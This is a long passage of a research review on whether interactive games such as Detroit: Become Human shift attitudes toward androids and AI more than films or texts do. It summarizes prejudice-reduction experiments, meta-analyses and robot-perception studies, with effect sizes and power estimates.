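The best reply is that believing in someone's suffering is different from responding to it. The control players in Pech and Caspar's experiment presumably knew that the outsider felt pain as much as anyone else, but their brains still responded less to it. If games reduce prejudice by strengthening that response, players don't need to believe anything new about minds, and only need to go along with the story's assumption that Kara feels. People may not need to assume even that, given how heavily cooperation counted in Ladak and colleagues' conjoint experiment.

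This reply works for conscious androids, if anyone ever builds them, but not for today's chatbots, because people disagree about whether chatbots suffer at all. Responding more strongly to suffering doesn't resolve that disagreement.

#### Indifference to machines may be correct

Many people who hold a prejudice believe that prejudice is wrong. A game can make them notice the conflict, and they can resolve it by changing their attitude. Someone who deletes a chatbot without hesitation usually has no such conflict, because there is no widely shared rule against doing so. If current AIs feel nothing, as Suleyman argues, that person isn't making a moral mistake.

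Shared norms seem to help efforts against prejudice. *The Scope and Limits of Reducing Prejudice Based on Intergroup Contact* argues that the best conditions for contact between groups are hard to create in societies that don't generally accept equality, citing attitudes toward Roma people in Hungary as an example. Norms may also inflate the measured effects, because people who know that prejudice looks bad have a reason to hide it after a game draws attention to it. Questions about robots have no equally obvious right answer, so part of the 0.24 effect might not carry over to them.

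But the Hungarian experiment is also the best evidence against this objection. Simonovits and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed that it was great that some bars still didn't admit Roma. The average answer was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is full agreement. Many participants were evidently willing to express their prejudice, rather than secretly ashamed of a view that everyone around them condemned. The game seems to have reduced their prejudice anyway. If that result is right, a story can change attitudes without appealing to a norm players already accept. Kende's second experiment makes the result less certain, and Kende cites the limits set by the social context as one lesson of that experiment's failure.

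Opinions about androids are also less settled than opinions about Roma people, whom Hungarians hear about from childhood. An android game could therefore have a larger effect than the average for other topics, even without a shared norm to appeal to. There isn't enough evidence to say which of these differences matters more.

In research on prejudice, a lower score is an improvement, but greater concern for artificial beings may not be, because indifference toward them could be correct. If *Detroit* makes players more protective of chatbots that feel nothing, it has made their attitudes less accurate. An experiment that measures this change can't determine whether players ought to have changed.

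#### The androids may stand for people

Players might also learn something from *Detroit* about prejudice against people. Schubert's *Liberty for Androids!* describes how closely the game's story follows the American civil rights movement. In the chapter "Freedom March", the player picks slogans for Markus's followers to chant, including "No More Slavery" and "We Have a Dream". Markus can lead a peaceful or a violent uprising, a choice that recalls the usual contrast between Martin Luther King and Malcolm X. The city of Detroit had a civil rights march, the Walk to Freedom, in 1963 and a riot in 1967.

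A player who notices all this could develop stronger views on racism without changing their opinion of robots. Readers of *Animal Farm* likewise don't usually change their minds about pigs. Pech and Caspar's experiment makes this more plausible, because their players apparently carried something over from a fictional minority to a real person.

Cage, the game's director, has described the story in both ways. Bubnowska quotes his remark about segregation, while Schubert reports that he also said "my story's about androids who want to be free". His intentions don't determine how players understand the game.

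A better reply is that the allegory depends on the literal story. Players who feel nothing when androids have to stand at the back of the bus won't feel the injustice this is supposed to represent. Players also form opinions of invented groups themselves, as they did of the aliens in *Exploring the future*. And if the story is what made the Irish students more open to android childcare, they probably didn't think it was only about race.

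Still, the allegory lets players direct their sympathy toward human groups instead of machines. The objection is therefore a reason to expect *Detroit* to affect attitudes toward machines less than a game with no human parallel would, though it doesn't show that *Detroit* has no effect. Researchers could test this by asking players about conscious androids, today's chatbots and human minorities, and comparing their answers with those of people who had played an unrelated game.

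| How players understand the androids | Concern for conscious androids | Concern for today's chatbots | Prejudice against human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| As imaginary machines that feel | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| As a guide to real machines | Rises | Rises | Stays the same |
| As a symbol of oppressed people | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

Real results would be less clear-cut, because one player can understand the androids in several ways, and sympathy may spread between groups, as it seems to have done from Roma to refugees. All five questions in the Irish experiment were about machines or technology, so they couldn't have detected an effect on prejudice against people.

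Changing the game would be a stronger test. Half the players could play the march as it is, with its civil rights slogans, while the other half play a version in which the androids make demands that only machines would make, such as an end to memory wipes and a right to spare parts. If the allegory diverts sympathy from machines to people, the second version should improve players' attitudes toward machines more than the original does, and their attitudes toward human minorities less.

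## Playing compared with watching or reading

Players of the Hungarian game became less prejudiced against Roma people, but a short story about the same landlords might have reduced prejudice just as much. The second premise of the claim about *Detroit* is that making choices adds to a story's effect on attitudes. A clean test would compare the game with a passive version that has the same content and length. Several studies have compared playing with watching or reading, but few matched both content and length.

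### Differences other than choice

Three experiments in *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game on Immersion* (2018) show how hard it is to remove a game's choices without changing anything else. They used *Against All Odds*, an online game in which the player flees an unnamed country after a military coup. The first experiment compared the game with a Dutch television program about refugees and a newspaper interview with a father and daughter who had fled Syria. If the interview had had a stronger effect, the reason could have been that its refugees were real. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote a description of the events in the game. This made the content similar, but people read the description in about two and a half minutes, while the game took about 15. The third experiment used a recording of the game. The researchers cut the loading screens and many of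 the repeated attempts, which left a video of just over six minutes, so viewers still spent less than half as long with the story as players did.

Some comparisons change several things at once. *Detroit* appears in *The Impact of Interactive Narratives on Fostering Social Empathy*, a trial about empathy and mental health rather than attitudes toward machines. Its interactive condition includes moral decisions, virtual reality and shifts between characters' perspectives, while the comparison group gets a linear story. If the interactive group ends up more empathetic, the reason could be virtual reality rather than the decisions.

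Other experiments test an interactive story as a whole. Dillman Carpentier, Parrott and Northup (2017), in *A Test of Interactive Narrative as a Tool Against Prejudice*, had people play an immigrant crossing illegally from Mexico into the United States. The story produced warmer feelings toward Mexicans in the US, and people with warmer feelings supported social services for Mexican immigrants more. This is further evidence that stories with choices can improve attitudes, but a film of the same crossing might have had the same effect.

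Interactivity also involves more than making choices. The player of *Detroit* decides what Kara does, but also walks her around the house and presses buttons in time to win her fights. Someone watching a recording does none of these things. If players' attitudes changed more than viewers' did, the cause might be the sense of moving Kara's body, in which case a game with no decisions about the plot would work equally well.

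### Results in favor of playing

The best-known results in favor of playing come from *Darfur is Dying*, in which the player is a refugee who has to leave a camp and avoid capture by a militia. *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game on Immersion* summarizes two experiments that Peng, Lee and Heeter published on the game in 2010. In the first, players were more willing to help people in Darfur than readers of a text about the crisis were. In the second, players were more willing to help than people who watched the game without playing it.

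Steinemann and colleagues followed this up in 2015 with four versions of the same story: the game, a text with choices, a text without choices and a video. Afterwards, they asked participants to donate part of their payment to a charity for refugees. People who had made choices donated more. The text with choices raised donations as much as the game did, which suggests that the decisions mattered more than the graphics.

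These results are weaker than they look. In *Interactive Narratives Affecting Social Change*, the same group (Steinemann, Iten and colleagues) later called both sets of experiments underpowered, so any effect the experiments found is likely to be an overestimate. Neither set used a yoked design, so players and viewers may have seen different events. This could matter a lot with *Darfur is Dying*, because the vast majority of players in the 2015 study lost. Seeing a refugee get caught may affect people differently from seeing one escape, whether they are playing or watching.

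In *Play to Win Over* (2018), Jacobs compared *My Cotton Picking Life*, a game about forced labor in the cotton fields of Uzbekistan, with a campaign video on the same subject. The 237 participants filled in three attitude scales, about the workload of cotton picking, empowerment, and denial of the problem. Players' attitudes about workload changed more than viewers' did. With three scales, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 14%, but the result is plausible because doing a tedious job in a game may convey the tedium better than a video. Attitudes about workload are closer to beliefs about working conditions than to views of how people should treat the workers. The video was also a separate production, so the two groups differed in what they saw as well as in whether they played.

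The game most like *Detroit* in these tests is *Hellblade: Senua's Sacrifice*, a commercial game whose heroine has psychosis. In *Reducing Mental Health Stigma Through Identification With Video Game Avatars*, Ferchaud, Seibert and colleagues (2020) analyzed data from 198 students who either played its first 45 minutes or watched a recording of another student's session. Players were more absorbed in the story than viewers were. More absorbed students identified more with Senua, and those who identified more were more willing to have people with mental illness as neighbors, friends or in-laws. The researchers found no similar indirect link between playing and stereotypes, such as the belief that people with mental illness are dangerous.

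Ferchaud and colleagues conclude that playing seems to be key to reducing stigma. But random assignment supports only the first step in their explanation, that playing leads to absorption. Students who were already comfortable with mental illness may have found it easier to identify with Senua, and the later steps would then appear in the data even if the game had changed nobody's attitudes. Ferchaud and colleagues also don't report whether players as a group ended up more accepting than viewers, and their conclusion depends on that comparison. *Hellblade* has a fixed plot, so the experiment tests the effect of controlling a character rather than choosing what happens to her.

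The best evidence on the effect of choosing itself comes from *Eliciting Behavior From Interactive Narratives*, a series of experiments with simple online stories. Some readers made a character's choices and others didn't, and the researchers kept differences in graphics, sound or controls from affecting the comparison. Readers who made the choices felt more connected to the character, and this connection made them more likely to perform a charitable act that suited the character, even though they had not practiced charity within the story. As with the *Hellblade* result, the effect works through an intermediate feeling and has the same weakness, since people who connect easily with characters may be more generous anyway. Still, the experiments tested choice itself and measured what people did rather than what they said.

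### A yoked experiment with 634 people

In 2016, Steinemann and colleagues ran the most careful test so far, and they registered their analysis in advance. They adapted an article about a single parent of three who unexpectedly becomes homeless. In the interactive version, 331 people made eight decisions, such as whether to stay with their mother or their best friend. Another 303 people read the versions those decisions produced, so players and readers as groups got the same set of stories. Participants then chose how much of a one-dollar reward to give to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity.

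Both groups gave about 30 cents. The estimated effect of choosing was one cent, with a 95% confidence interval from about five cents less to seven cents more.

That estimate leaves out any effect that works through readers' feelings about the story, which the researchers modeled separately. People who made the decisions felt more responsible for what happened, by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with about two cents more in donations, so this path adds about 1.6 cents. The paths through identification and appreciation of the story nearly cancel out, so together the paths add about two cents.

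These results only partly support the idea that games persuade by making players feel responsible. Choosing did make people feel responsible, but those who felt more responsible were hardly more generous, and the link was not statistically significant. People who identified more with the homeless parent gave less. Part of the reason seems to be that the 23% of participants who had been through something similar identified more and gave less, perhaps because they needed the money. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the negative link was no longer significant, but there was still no sign of a positive one.

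The experiment has two limitations as evidence about *Detroit*. It measured donations, and a person's attitude toward homeless people can improve even if they don't give away part of a dollar. It also had no group that skipped the story, so possibly neither version affected donations.

### Do the choices need higher stakes?

Steinemann and colleagues suggest that the decisions they gave players were too trivial. A player who leaves an important letter until the evening loses one of four days for packing, with no further consequences, and every version ends with a friend offering the family a home. In *Darfur is Dying*, by contrast, one mistake can end the game. If high stakes make choosing persuasive, *Detroit* has an advantage, because a player who hesitates can get Alice killed.

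Shaza, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Meaningful Game Narratives on Attitudes towards Racial Outgroups*, had 70 participants play a fantasy game in which the hero has to work with Zork, a mage from a clan of outcasts. Half of them got one extra decision, whether to save Zork or their own town, and a warning that their choices could have severe consequences. Before and after playing, everyone rated their feelings toward people of another race from 0 to 100. The average rose by 10 points in the group with the extra decision and by 12 points in the other group.

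With 35 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it can't exclude a moderate advantage for high stakes. It also had no group that did something else between the two questionnaires, so it's unclear whether the game caused the rises. If it did, this would be another case of players carrying sympathy from an invented group to real people.

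In *Against All Odds*, players go to prison or die if they refuse to sign a declaration of support for the regime, pack too slowly or stay with an injured friend, and they then have to repeat the level. In the first two experiments, with 134 and 94 participants, players were about as willing to help refugees as people who had watched or read something, and about as willing as people who had received no story. As with the donations, the story itself may have had no effect for the choices to strengthen.

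The third experiment involved 161 pupils at Dutch secondary schools, who answered questions before and after playing the game or watching a recording of it. Willingness to help rose slightly among the viewers and fell slightly among the players. The published effect size implies a *p*-value of almost exactly 0.05 for the difference between these changes. This is weak evidence that watching worked better, and it counts against any large advantage for playing.

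Playing had mixed effects on how the pupils related to the refugee. Players felt more strongly than viewers that they were in the character's body (*d* = 0.32), but they saw the character as less similar to themselves (*d* = −0.41). One possible reason is that players can't finish the game without abandoning a friend, so those who would never do that may conclude that the refugee isn't like them. In *Detroit*, the story usually continues after a bad decision, so players can keep acting in character.

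The researchers suggest that the game also failed because working out which button to press distracted players from the refugees. In the first two experiments, both the text and the video drew people in more than the game did. Even the two-and-a-half-minute description made people more eager to finish than 15 minutes of play did.

### An experiment that seemed to favor watching

*Playing below the poverty line* (Roussos and Dovidio, 2016) is one of the few studies with the three groups needed to test both whether a story changes attitudes and whether playing it changes them more than watching it. It used *SPENT*, a game in which the player is an unemployed single parent who has to get through a month on $1,000. The player decides, for example, whether to repair the car or take the bus, and taking the bus can mean arriving late too often and losing the job. Some of the 227 participants played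 *SPENT*, some watched a recording of someone else playing it, and the rest played a game about preparing a town for natural disasters.

The table gives the averages, adjusted for age, gender, income and political views.

| Measure | Disaster game | Played *SPENT* | Watched *SPENT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the poor (1 to 50) | 32.40 | 34.34 | 36.43 |
| Empathic concern (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
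| Support for anti-poverty policies (1 to 6) | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.72 |
| Belief that the poor control their situation (1 to 6) | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.86 |

Viewers differed significantly from the disaster-game group on all four measures, while players differed significantly only on empathic concern. Roussos and Dovidio conclude that watching *SPENT*, but not playing it, improves attitudes toward the poor.

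On average, players differed from the disaster-game group in the same direction as viewers on every measure, but by about half as much. Players' extra warmth toward the poor was about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the average effect of games on explicit attitudes. A study of this size would usually miss an effect that small. The researchers report no direct comparison of viewers with players on warmth, but the gap is 2.1 points, and the published standard errors suggest a *p*-value of around 0.2. They did compare the two groups directly on empathic concern, and viewers scored higher, with a *p*-value of 0.057.

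The viewers' results are probably also too favorable. Participants watched one of four recordings, and the researchers removed everyone who had seen the first one. They did this partly because it was much shorter than the others, which is a reasonable reason to exclude them, but also because its viewers showed less empathy, liking and change in their beliefs. Removing viewers for that second reason raises the average of those who remain.

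Players and viewers may also have seen different amounts of the story. Among players, 45% reached the end of the month and the rest ran out of money earlier. The paper gives the share of viewers who saw a complete month as 41% in one place and 62% in another. If 62% is right, viewers learned about more of the problems that poor people face than players did. This could have affected the comparison, because players who got further tended to feel more empathy.

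Still, Roussos and Dovidio suggest that choosing could backfire, because a player who makes every decision may conclude that the outcome depends on good decisions and that poor people therefore have only themselves to blame. In this experiment, however, the *SPENT* players believed slightly less than the disaster-game group that the poor control their situation. To see whether the effect appeared in particular people, Roussos and Dovidio then measured how far 47 undergraduates believed that success in society depends on merit. At least a week later, the students played either *SPENT* or a game about recycling.

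Students with a strong belief in merit tended to blame the poor whichever game they played. Those with a weak belief blamed the poor more after *SPENT* than after the recycling game, and felt about 1.5 points colder toward them on an 11-point scale. But the study was very small, and the items measuring belief in merit weren't very consistent with one another. There was also no group that watched *SPENT*, so the students' reaction could have come from the story rather than from making decisions. By contrast, in Ruggiero's 2015 study of the same game, as summarized by Shaza and colleagues, players had more positive attitudes toward homeless people than readers of a first-person account did, although *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game on Immersion* notes that the effect wasn't significant immediately after play.

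If the effect is real, it could apply to androids. A player whose Kara breaks her programming might decide that any android can disobey, and think less of those that carry out cruel orders. This would fit the English experiment in which players of "Stormy Night" were more inclined to find an android guilty, although that result has other explanations.

### Readers who resist the character

*Interactive Narratives* reports the largest set of experiments on stories with choices, with 4,139 participants in three studies. The stories follow a physically disabled or transgender person who needs to use a public bathroom. In the first study, interactive stories could give readers a sense of agency and immerse them, which was linked to empathy. But readers with strong prejudice against the group portrayed were harder to immerse, especially when the protagonist was transgender.

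The researchers tried two ways to make highly prejudiced readers more immersed. In the second study, some readers learned only at the end that the protagonist was transgender, so that they would first get to know the character as an individual. Among highly prejudiced readers, this reduced immersion and led to less empathy. In the third study, the protagonist was presented as sharing the reader's political views, which didn't make highly prejudiced readers any more immersed.

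The failure of the delayed reveal is evidence against one of *Detroit*'s main techniques, which is to reveal only late in the game that Alice is an android. Prejudiced readers may have felt tricked, and players hostile to the idea of machine feelings could react the same way. But *Detroit* gives players hours to get attached to Alice before the reveal, and far fewer people have strong feelings against androids than against transgender people.

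A bigger problem is that if choices persuade by immersing people, they will help least with those who are hardest to immerse, who are also those whose attitudes have the most room to improve. An experiment that recruits science-fiction fans could then find that making choices improves attitudes, while the same game does nothing for people who dismiss the idea of caring about a machine.

### Why the averages don't settle the question

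Since direct tests are scarce and inconsistent, it's tempting to compare the average effect of games with the average effect of books and films. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined 40 results on attitudes from 7,132 people and found an average correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and agreement with its message. With two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* converts to *d* as follows:

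$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{2 \times 0.19}{\sqrt{1-0.19^2}} \approx 0.39$$

Kolek and colleagues' average for games was 0.24. Passive stories therefore seem to change attitudes about 60% more than games do.

But other reviews give different averages for passive stories. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on films, television and radio published up to 2020. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, these stories changed attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40). An earlier review, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, covered 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a correlation of 0.063, or a *d* of about 0.13, for attitudes, intentions and behavior together.

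| Review | Type of story | Average effect (*d* or *g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Stories in various media | 0.39 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Film, television and radio | 0.28 |
| Kolek and colleagues | Games | 0.24 |
| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | Health stories | 0.13 |

These reviews can't show that choices make stories less persuasive, as someone might argue from the first, or that they nearly double the effect, as someone might argue from the last. The studies they cover used different stories, topics and comparison groups. Games might have a lower average even if choices make stories more persuasive, because researchers tested games on more stubborn attitudes or because some compared players with people who had read about the same subject.

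Effects also differ by study setting. In Rahmani and colleagues' review, the average effect across all outcomes was 0.32 in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments. That gap is larger than the one between games and passive stories in Braddock and Dillard's review, so the difference between games and passive stories could come from a different mix of laboratory and field studies, even if both are equally persuasive.

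The reviews do establish that a story can change attitudes without offering any choices, even when its makers don't intend it to. Rahmani and colleagues found almost the same average effect for stories made mainly to entertain (0.24) as for those designed to persuade (0.23). This suggests that a commercial game like *Detroit* could change attitudes, but the finding applies equally to a television series with the same plot.

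Another review, *Present, empathetic, and persuaded* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024), examined immersion rather than choice. It combined 25 results from studies that compared the same kind of storytelling in more and less immersive media, and found that the more immersive versions had small positive effects on empathy and persuasion. *Building long-term empathy* defines immersion as how far a medium can sustain a "vivid illusion of reality", and separately defines interactivity as how far users can influence the content in real time. Either can occur without the other, as in a virtual-reality film that gives viewers no decisions to make, or the Hungarian text game, which offered decisions but no surroundings. The review is therefore a reason to expect a larger effect from *Detroit* in a headset, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the game's choices.

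### How large an advantage the tests could have missed

A study that finds no difference between players and viewers is informative only if it would have noticed one. By the 16/*d*² rule, the smallest difference that a study with *n* people per group can reliably detect is

$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{16}{n}}$$

For Steinemann and colleagues' experiment, with an average of 317 people per group, this is √(16/317), or about 0.22. The other figures in the table assume equal group sizes where the exact numbers aren't available. The cotton study and the third experiment with *Against All Odds* measured attitudes before play, which improves somewhat on these figures.

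| Test | People per group | Detectable difference (*d*) | Who changed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinemann and colleagues | 317 | 0.22 | Neither |
| *Play to Win Over* | about 118 | 0.37 | Players, on workload |
| Ferchaud and colleagues | about 99 | 0.40 | Not reported |
| *Against All Odds*, third experiment | about 80 | 0.45 | Viewers, slightly |
| Roussos and Dovidio | about 76 | 0.46 | Viewers, not clearly |
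| *Against All Odds*, first experiment | about 34 | 0.69 | Neither |
| *Against All Odds*, second experiment | about 29 | 0.74 | Neither |

Only the first of these studies could reliably detect an advantage of playing over watching or reading as small as the full average effect of games. If choosing accounts for half of that effect and the story for the other half, even Steinemann and colleagues had only a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect of choosing.

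So the evidence counts against a large advantage for choosing, at least with low-stakes decisions, but a small advantage or disadvantage is still possible. None of the experiments involved an artificial being, and a player's sense of controlling a character could matter either more or less when the character is a machine that other people give orders to.

Experimenters try to give both groups the same amount of story, which removes one advantage that choices may have at home, where people decide for themselves when to stop. Achanta spent over 100 hours unlocking the endings of *Detroit*, and few people would spend that long rewatching a film. Rahmani and colleagues make a similar suggestion about stories in general. In the few studies that compared stories with plain messages of equivalent content, stories had no clear advantage, so their main strength may be that they attract large audiences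 and hold their attention. Choices could therefore help *Detroit* change more minds than a film by keeping players with Kara for longer, even if making the decisions had no effect of its own. This would require attitudes to keep shifting after the first hour or two, which these experiments didn't test because nobody in them played for even one hour.

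## Stories, films and conversations about machines

Other researchers have tested how stories, films, video clips, arguments and chats affect attitudes toward machines. None of these formats has a branching plot, so the choices in *Detroit* matter only if the game changes attitudes more than these formats do.

### A one-page story about a robot

The Telenoid is a puppet-sized android that transmits a human operator's voice and expressions. In a field experiment at the Ars Electronica Center, a museum in Austria, 75 visitors held it on their laps and talked with it for five minutes. Beforehand, a random third of them read a one-page science-fiction story in which the Telenoid helps two people talk to each other. Another third read a factual leaflet of the same length, and the rest read nothing. Both texts described the robot's looks, functions and purpose, such as helping elderly people stay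 in touch with their families. *Tell Me Your Story, Robot*, by Mara, Appel and colleagues, reports the visitors' average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Read beforehand | Usefulness of the robot | Willingness to get and use one |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 5.24 | 3.95 |
| Leaflet | 4.50 | 2.74 |
| Nothing | 3.92 | 2.94 |

The story group scored higher than the leaflet group by about 0.65 standard deviations on usefulness and 0.8 on willingness. These are large effects for a page of text, and experiments this small tend to overestimate the effects they detect. The paper reports that the story group scored significantly higher than both other groups on both measures. But if the groups were about equal in size, the paper's correction for multiple comparisons gives a *p*-value of about 0.08 for the story against the leaflet on usefulness, and about 0.06 for the story against no text on willingness.

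According to *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), the same visitors found the robot less eerie if they had read the story than if they were in either of the other groups, apparently because they saw it as more humanlike. This is a little surprising, since robots that look almost human often unsettle people (the uncanny valley effect). Perhaps the story made the robot seem less like a strange object and more like a person. But visitors gave both ratings after the conversation, so those who enjoyed it may simply have rated the robot as more human. The androids in *Detroit* are also less eerie to begin with, because they look like ordinary people.

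Neither result concerns moral attitudes. A museum employee spoke through the Telenoid, so a visitor who wanted one at home may have wanted it as a device for talking to other people. Someone can find such a device useful without thinking it would be wrong to destroy it.

### A feature film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues gave people much more time with a robot character. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. *Robot and Frank* is about an aging jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends his service robot. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists interviewing the inventor of a time machine, and contains no robots. The students answered questions right after the film and again about 16 days later.

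The robot film gave viewers a much clearer idea of what care robots do. They scored one point higher than the other group on a five-point scale with statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and the gap was almost as large at the second test. But they were hardly more willing to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval about −0.3 to 0.7), and 0.12 points at the second test.

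Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of care robots felt that the robots fitted their own principles better, and were more willing to use one. As in the *Hellblade* experiment, random assignment supports only the first step, from the film to the clearer idea. The later steps may instead reflect students who already liked care robots thinking more about what the robots could do. Appel and colleagues also suggest that understanding a technology better puts some people off it, which could cancel out greater willingness in others. With 28 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.76 standard deviations, so a modest effect on willingness is still possible.

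The clearer idea is weak evidence that opinions changed, because anyone who has just watched a robot do chores for an old man can name some of those chores. Players of *Detroit* could similarly gain a detailed picture of android life without changing their opinions.

Stein and Banks (2023), in *Valenced media effects on robot-related attitudes and mental models*, experimentally varied whether media showed robots in a positive or negative light. Many of the participants' beliefs and attitudes stayed the same, but their ideas of what robots are and the distance they wanted to keep from humanlike robots changed slightly. This suggests that a single portrayal can have a small effect on social acceptance.

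### The robot films people remember

A lifetime of films may affect attitudes much more than a single film does, and researchers have used surveys to try to measure this longer exposure. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. Those who had seen more had less negative attitudes toward robots (*r* = −0.28), so the number of films accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Seeing *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *Wall-E*, which all have likable robots, was also individually weakly linked to better attitudes.

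Nearly half of the participants answered the survey at a London event built around *Blade Runner*, so the sample probably included many science-fiction fans. Riek and colleagues acknowledge that people who enjoy such films may already have been more interested in technology. They didn't ask when people had seen each film, how often, or whether they had watched it to the end.

Mental Floss' *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* describes an American study in which 379 adults aged 60 to 86 named, from memory, up to three films with robot characters. The more films they named, the more positive they were about robots, whatever the robots in those films were like. If the stories had changed people's attitudes, remembering *The Terminator* should have had a different effect from remembering *WALL·E*. The result fits better with the idea that people who like robots remember more films about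 them, although any exposure might also make robots feel more familiar.

In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) asked 410 Americans to name robot characters from memory and then showed them a video of a real robot. The characters people recalled had little connection with their ideas of what a robot is or how it works, but sympathy for those characters was linked to how people judged the real robot socially. Feelings about fictional robots could carry over to real ones, as the claim about *Detroit* requires, or some people could be inclined to warm to any robot, fictional or real.

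### Watching people harm a robot

In 2015, the robotics company Boston Dynamics released videos that showed its robots' balance. Employees kicked Spot, a four-legged robot, and shoved Atlas, a humanoid one, with a hockey stick. Many viewers were outraged, and the animal-rights group PETA commented.

In *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) tested 160 people's reactions to clips like these. Each person watched one clip. Some saw Spot or Atlas being attacked or demonstrating its abilities, and others saw a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The researchers expected people to credit the attacked robots with more of a mind, as earlier experiments had found, but viewers did not. They even rated Spot as less conscious when someone attacked it than when it was left alone.

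The attack did affect moral consideration, but only for Atlas, the humanoid robot. People who saw the attack on Atlas agreed more strongly that the robot deserved compassion and protection than people who saw Atlas unharmed (*p* = 0.002) or saw the attack on Spot (*p* = 0.006). Küster and colleagues take this as a sign that people may grant a robot moral status without believing that it is conscious.

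The comparison is imperfect, however, because the clips differed in more than the attack. In the harmless clip, Spot opens a door, which may be why it seemed so conscious. It is also easier to agree that a robot needs protection after watching someone hit it with a stick, just as people might say a painting needs protection after seeing a vandal approach it. With about 32 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on perceived consciousness.

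Clips of Spot and Atlas made viewers associate robots with more discomfort than clips of a Roomba did, but also made them more hopeful about AI's benefits. Average concern about AI wasn't significantly higher among Spot and Atlas viewers.

*Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022) reports two larger experiments that used footage of Atlas. In the harmful videos, a man keeps interfering with the robot's work and knocks it down, while in the neutral videos it works unharmed. The researchers measured empathy by asking participants how well words such as "softhearted" and "compassionate" described their feelings. All ratings were on five-point scales.

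| Experiment | Measure | Neutral video | Harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (559 people) | Empathy | 2.35 | 3.45 |
| First (559 people) | Liking for the robot | 3.70 | 3.84 |
| Second (396 people) | Empathy | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Second (396 people) | Liking for the robot | 3.56 | 3.42 |

Harm increased empathy in both experiments, though much less in the second. It slightly increased liking in the first experiment and slightly decreased it in the second, but the decrease was not significant. Grundke and colleagues suggest that a robot knocked over while trying to move a box seems bad at its job. People may then pity the robot while thinking less of it.

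The researchers also varied whether they described Atlas as a simple tool or as a machine that could think and feel. In the first experiment, a written description made no significant difference. In the second, a narrator described the robot during the video, and people felt more empathy when it was described as thinking and feeling (2.70 against 2.07), an effect about twice as large as that of showing harm. Showing harm raised empathy about equally under both descriptions, so people apparently don't need to think that a robot has feelings in order to feel sorry for it. *Detroit* could therefore evoke empathy even in players who doubt that machines can feel, though they may feel sorry for a robot without judging that it would be wrong to harm it.

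#### When mistreatment lowers concern

Learning about mistreatment can also have the opposite effect. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 519 people to imagine robots physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group read only this description. A second group also read that the robots' parts eventually wear out and the robots die. A third read that people send the robots to work in radioactive mines, where radiation kills them early. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that it would be wrong to harm such a robot, exploit it, override its will or let it die.

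Moral concern averaged 51 in the first group, 49 in the second and 35 in the third. De Freitas and colleagues compare the participants to people who love animals but eat meat, and play down animals' minds to feel less uncomfortable about it. The third group did rate the robots as less able to understand harm, at 40 points compared with 47 in the first group.

But in the researchers' analysis, this lower estimate of the robots' minds explains only about 4 points of the 16-point drop in concern. Another explanation is that the text described the mines as too hazardous for humans. People who care about robots could still accept sacrificing one if a human might otherwise have to go in.

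*Detroit*'s androids also do work that people would rather not do, which might lower players' concern for them, but the game shows this work from the androids' side. The text about the mines describes a policy that benefits humans, while the Atlas videos show one robot and the man attacking it. People may be more sympathetic when they see a victim than when they read about a useful arrangement, though no experiment here compared the two directly.

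*Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and artificial entities* reports an experiment on the effect of taking a victim's perspective. The 273 participants read an article about an emulation, an AI made by scanning a human brain and copying it in software. The emulation works in a factory under unpleasant conditions, suffers psychologically, and is finally shut down as obsolete. Before reading, some participants were told to take the emulation's perspective, some were told to stay objective, and the rest received neither instruction.

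The instructions made no difference to moral concern for emulations, which averaged 3.95, 4.04 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale, in that order. Yet participants asked to take the emulation's perspective reported focusing more on its feelings. The lack of difference in moral concern is evidence against the idea that putting players in Kara's position is enough to make them care more about androids. But an instruction is a weak substitute for hours of play, and participants found the scenario rather hard to believe, rating it 2.5 out of 5. Everyone read the article, so the experiment can't show whether the emulation's story itself changed attitudes.

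### Arguments about minds and rights

A story can make people sympathize with a robot without giving them reasons to believe it has feelings. In another of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't, then wrote about why the arguments were probably true. Belief that robots could eventually be conscious averaged 6.4 out of 10 among those who heard that robots could have conscious minds and 3.0 in the other group.

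The first group was also more comfortable with the idea of robot staff in a shop (5.1 against 3.9) and more interested in a robot companion (3.5 against 1.9). There was no neutral group, so the professor who argued against robot minds could have caused some or all of these differences. These questions also measure social acceptance. Given a choice of two organizations to receive a donation, 50% of the first group and 40% of the second chose the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also described the society as promoting humanlike robots, so choosing it doesn't necessarily reflect concern about cruelty.

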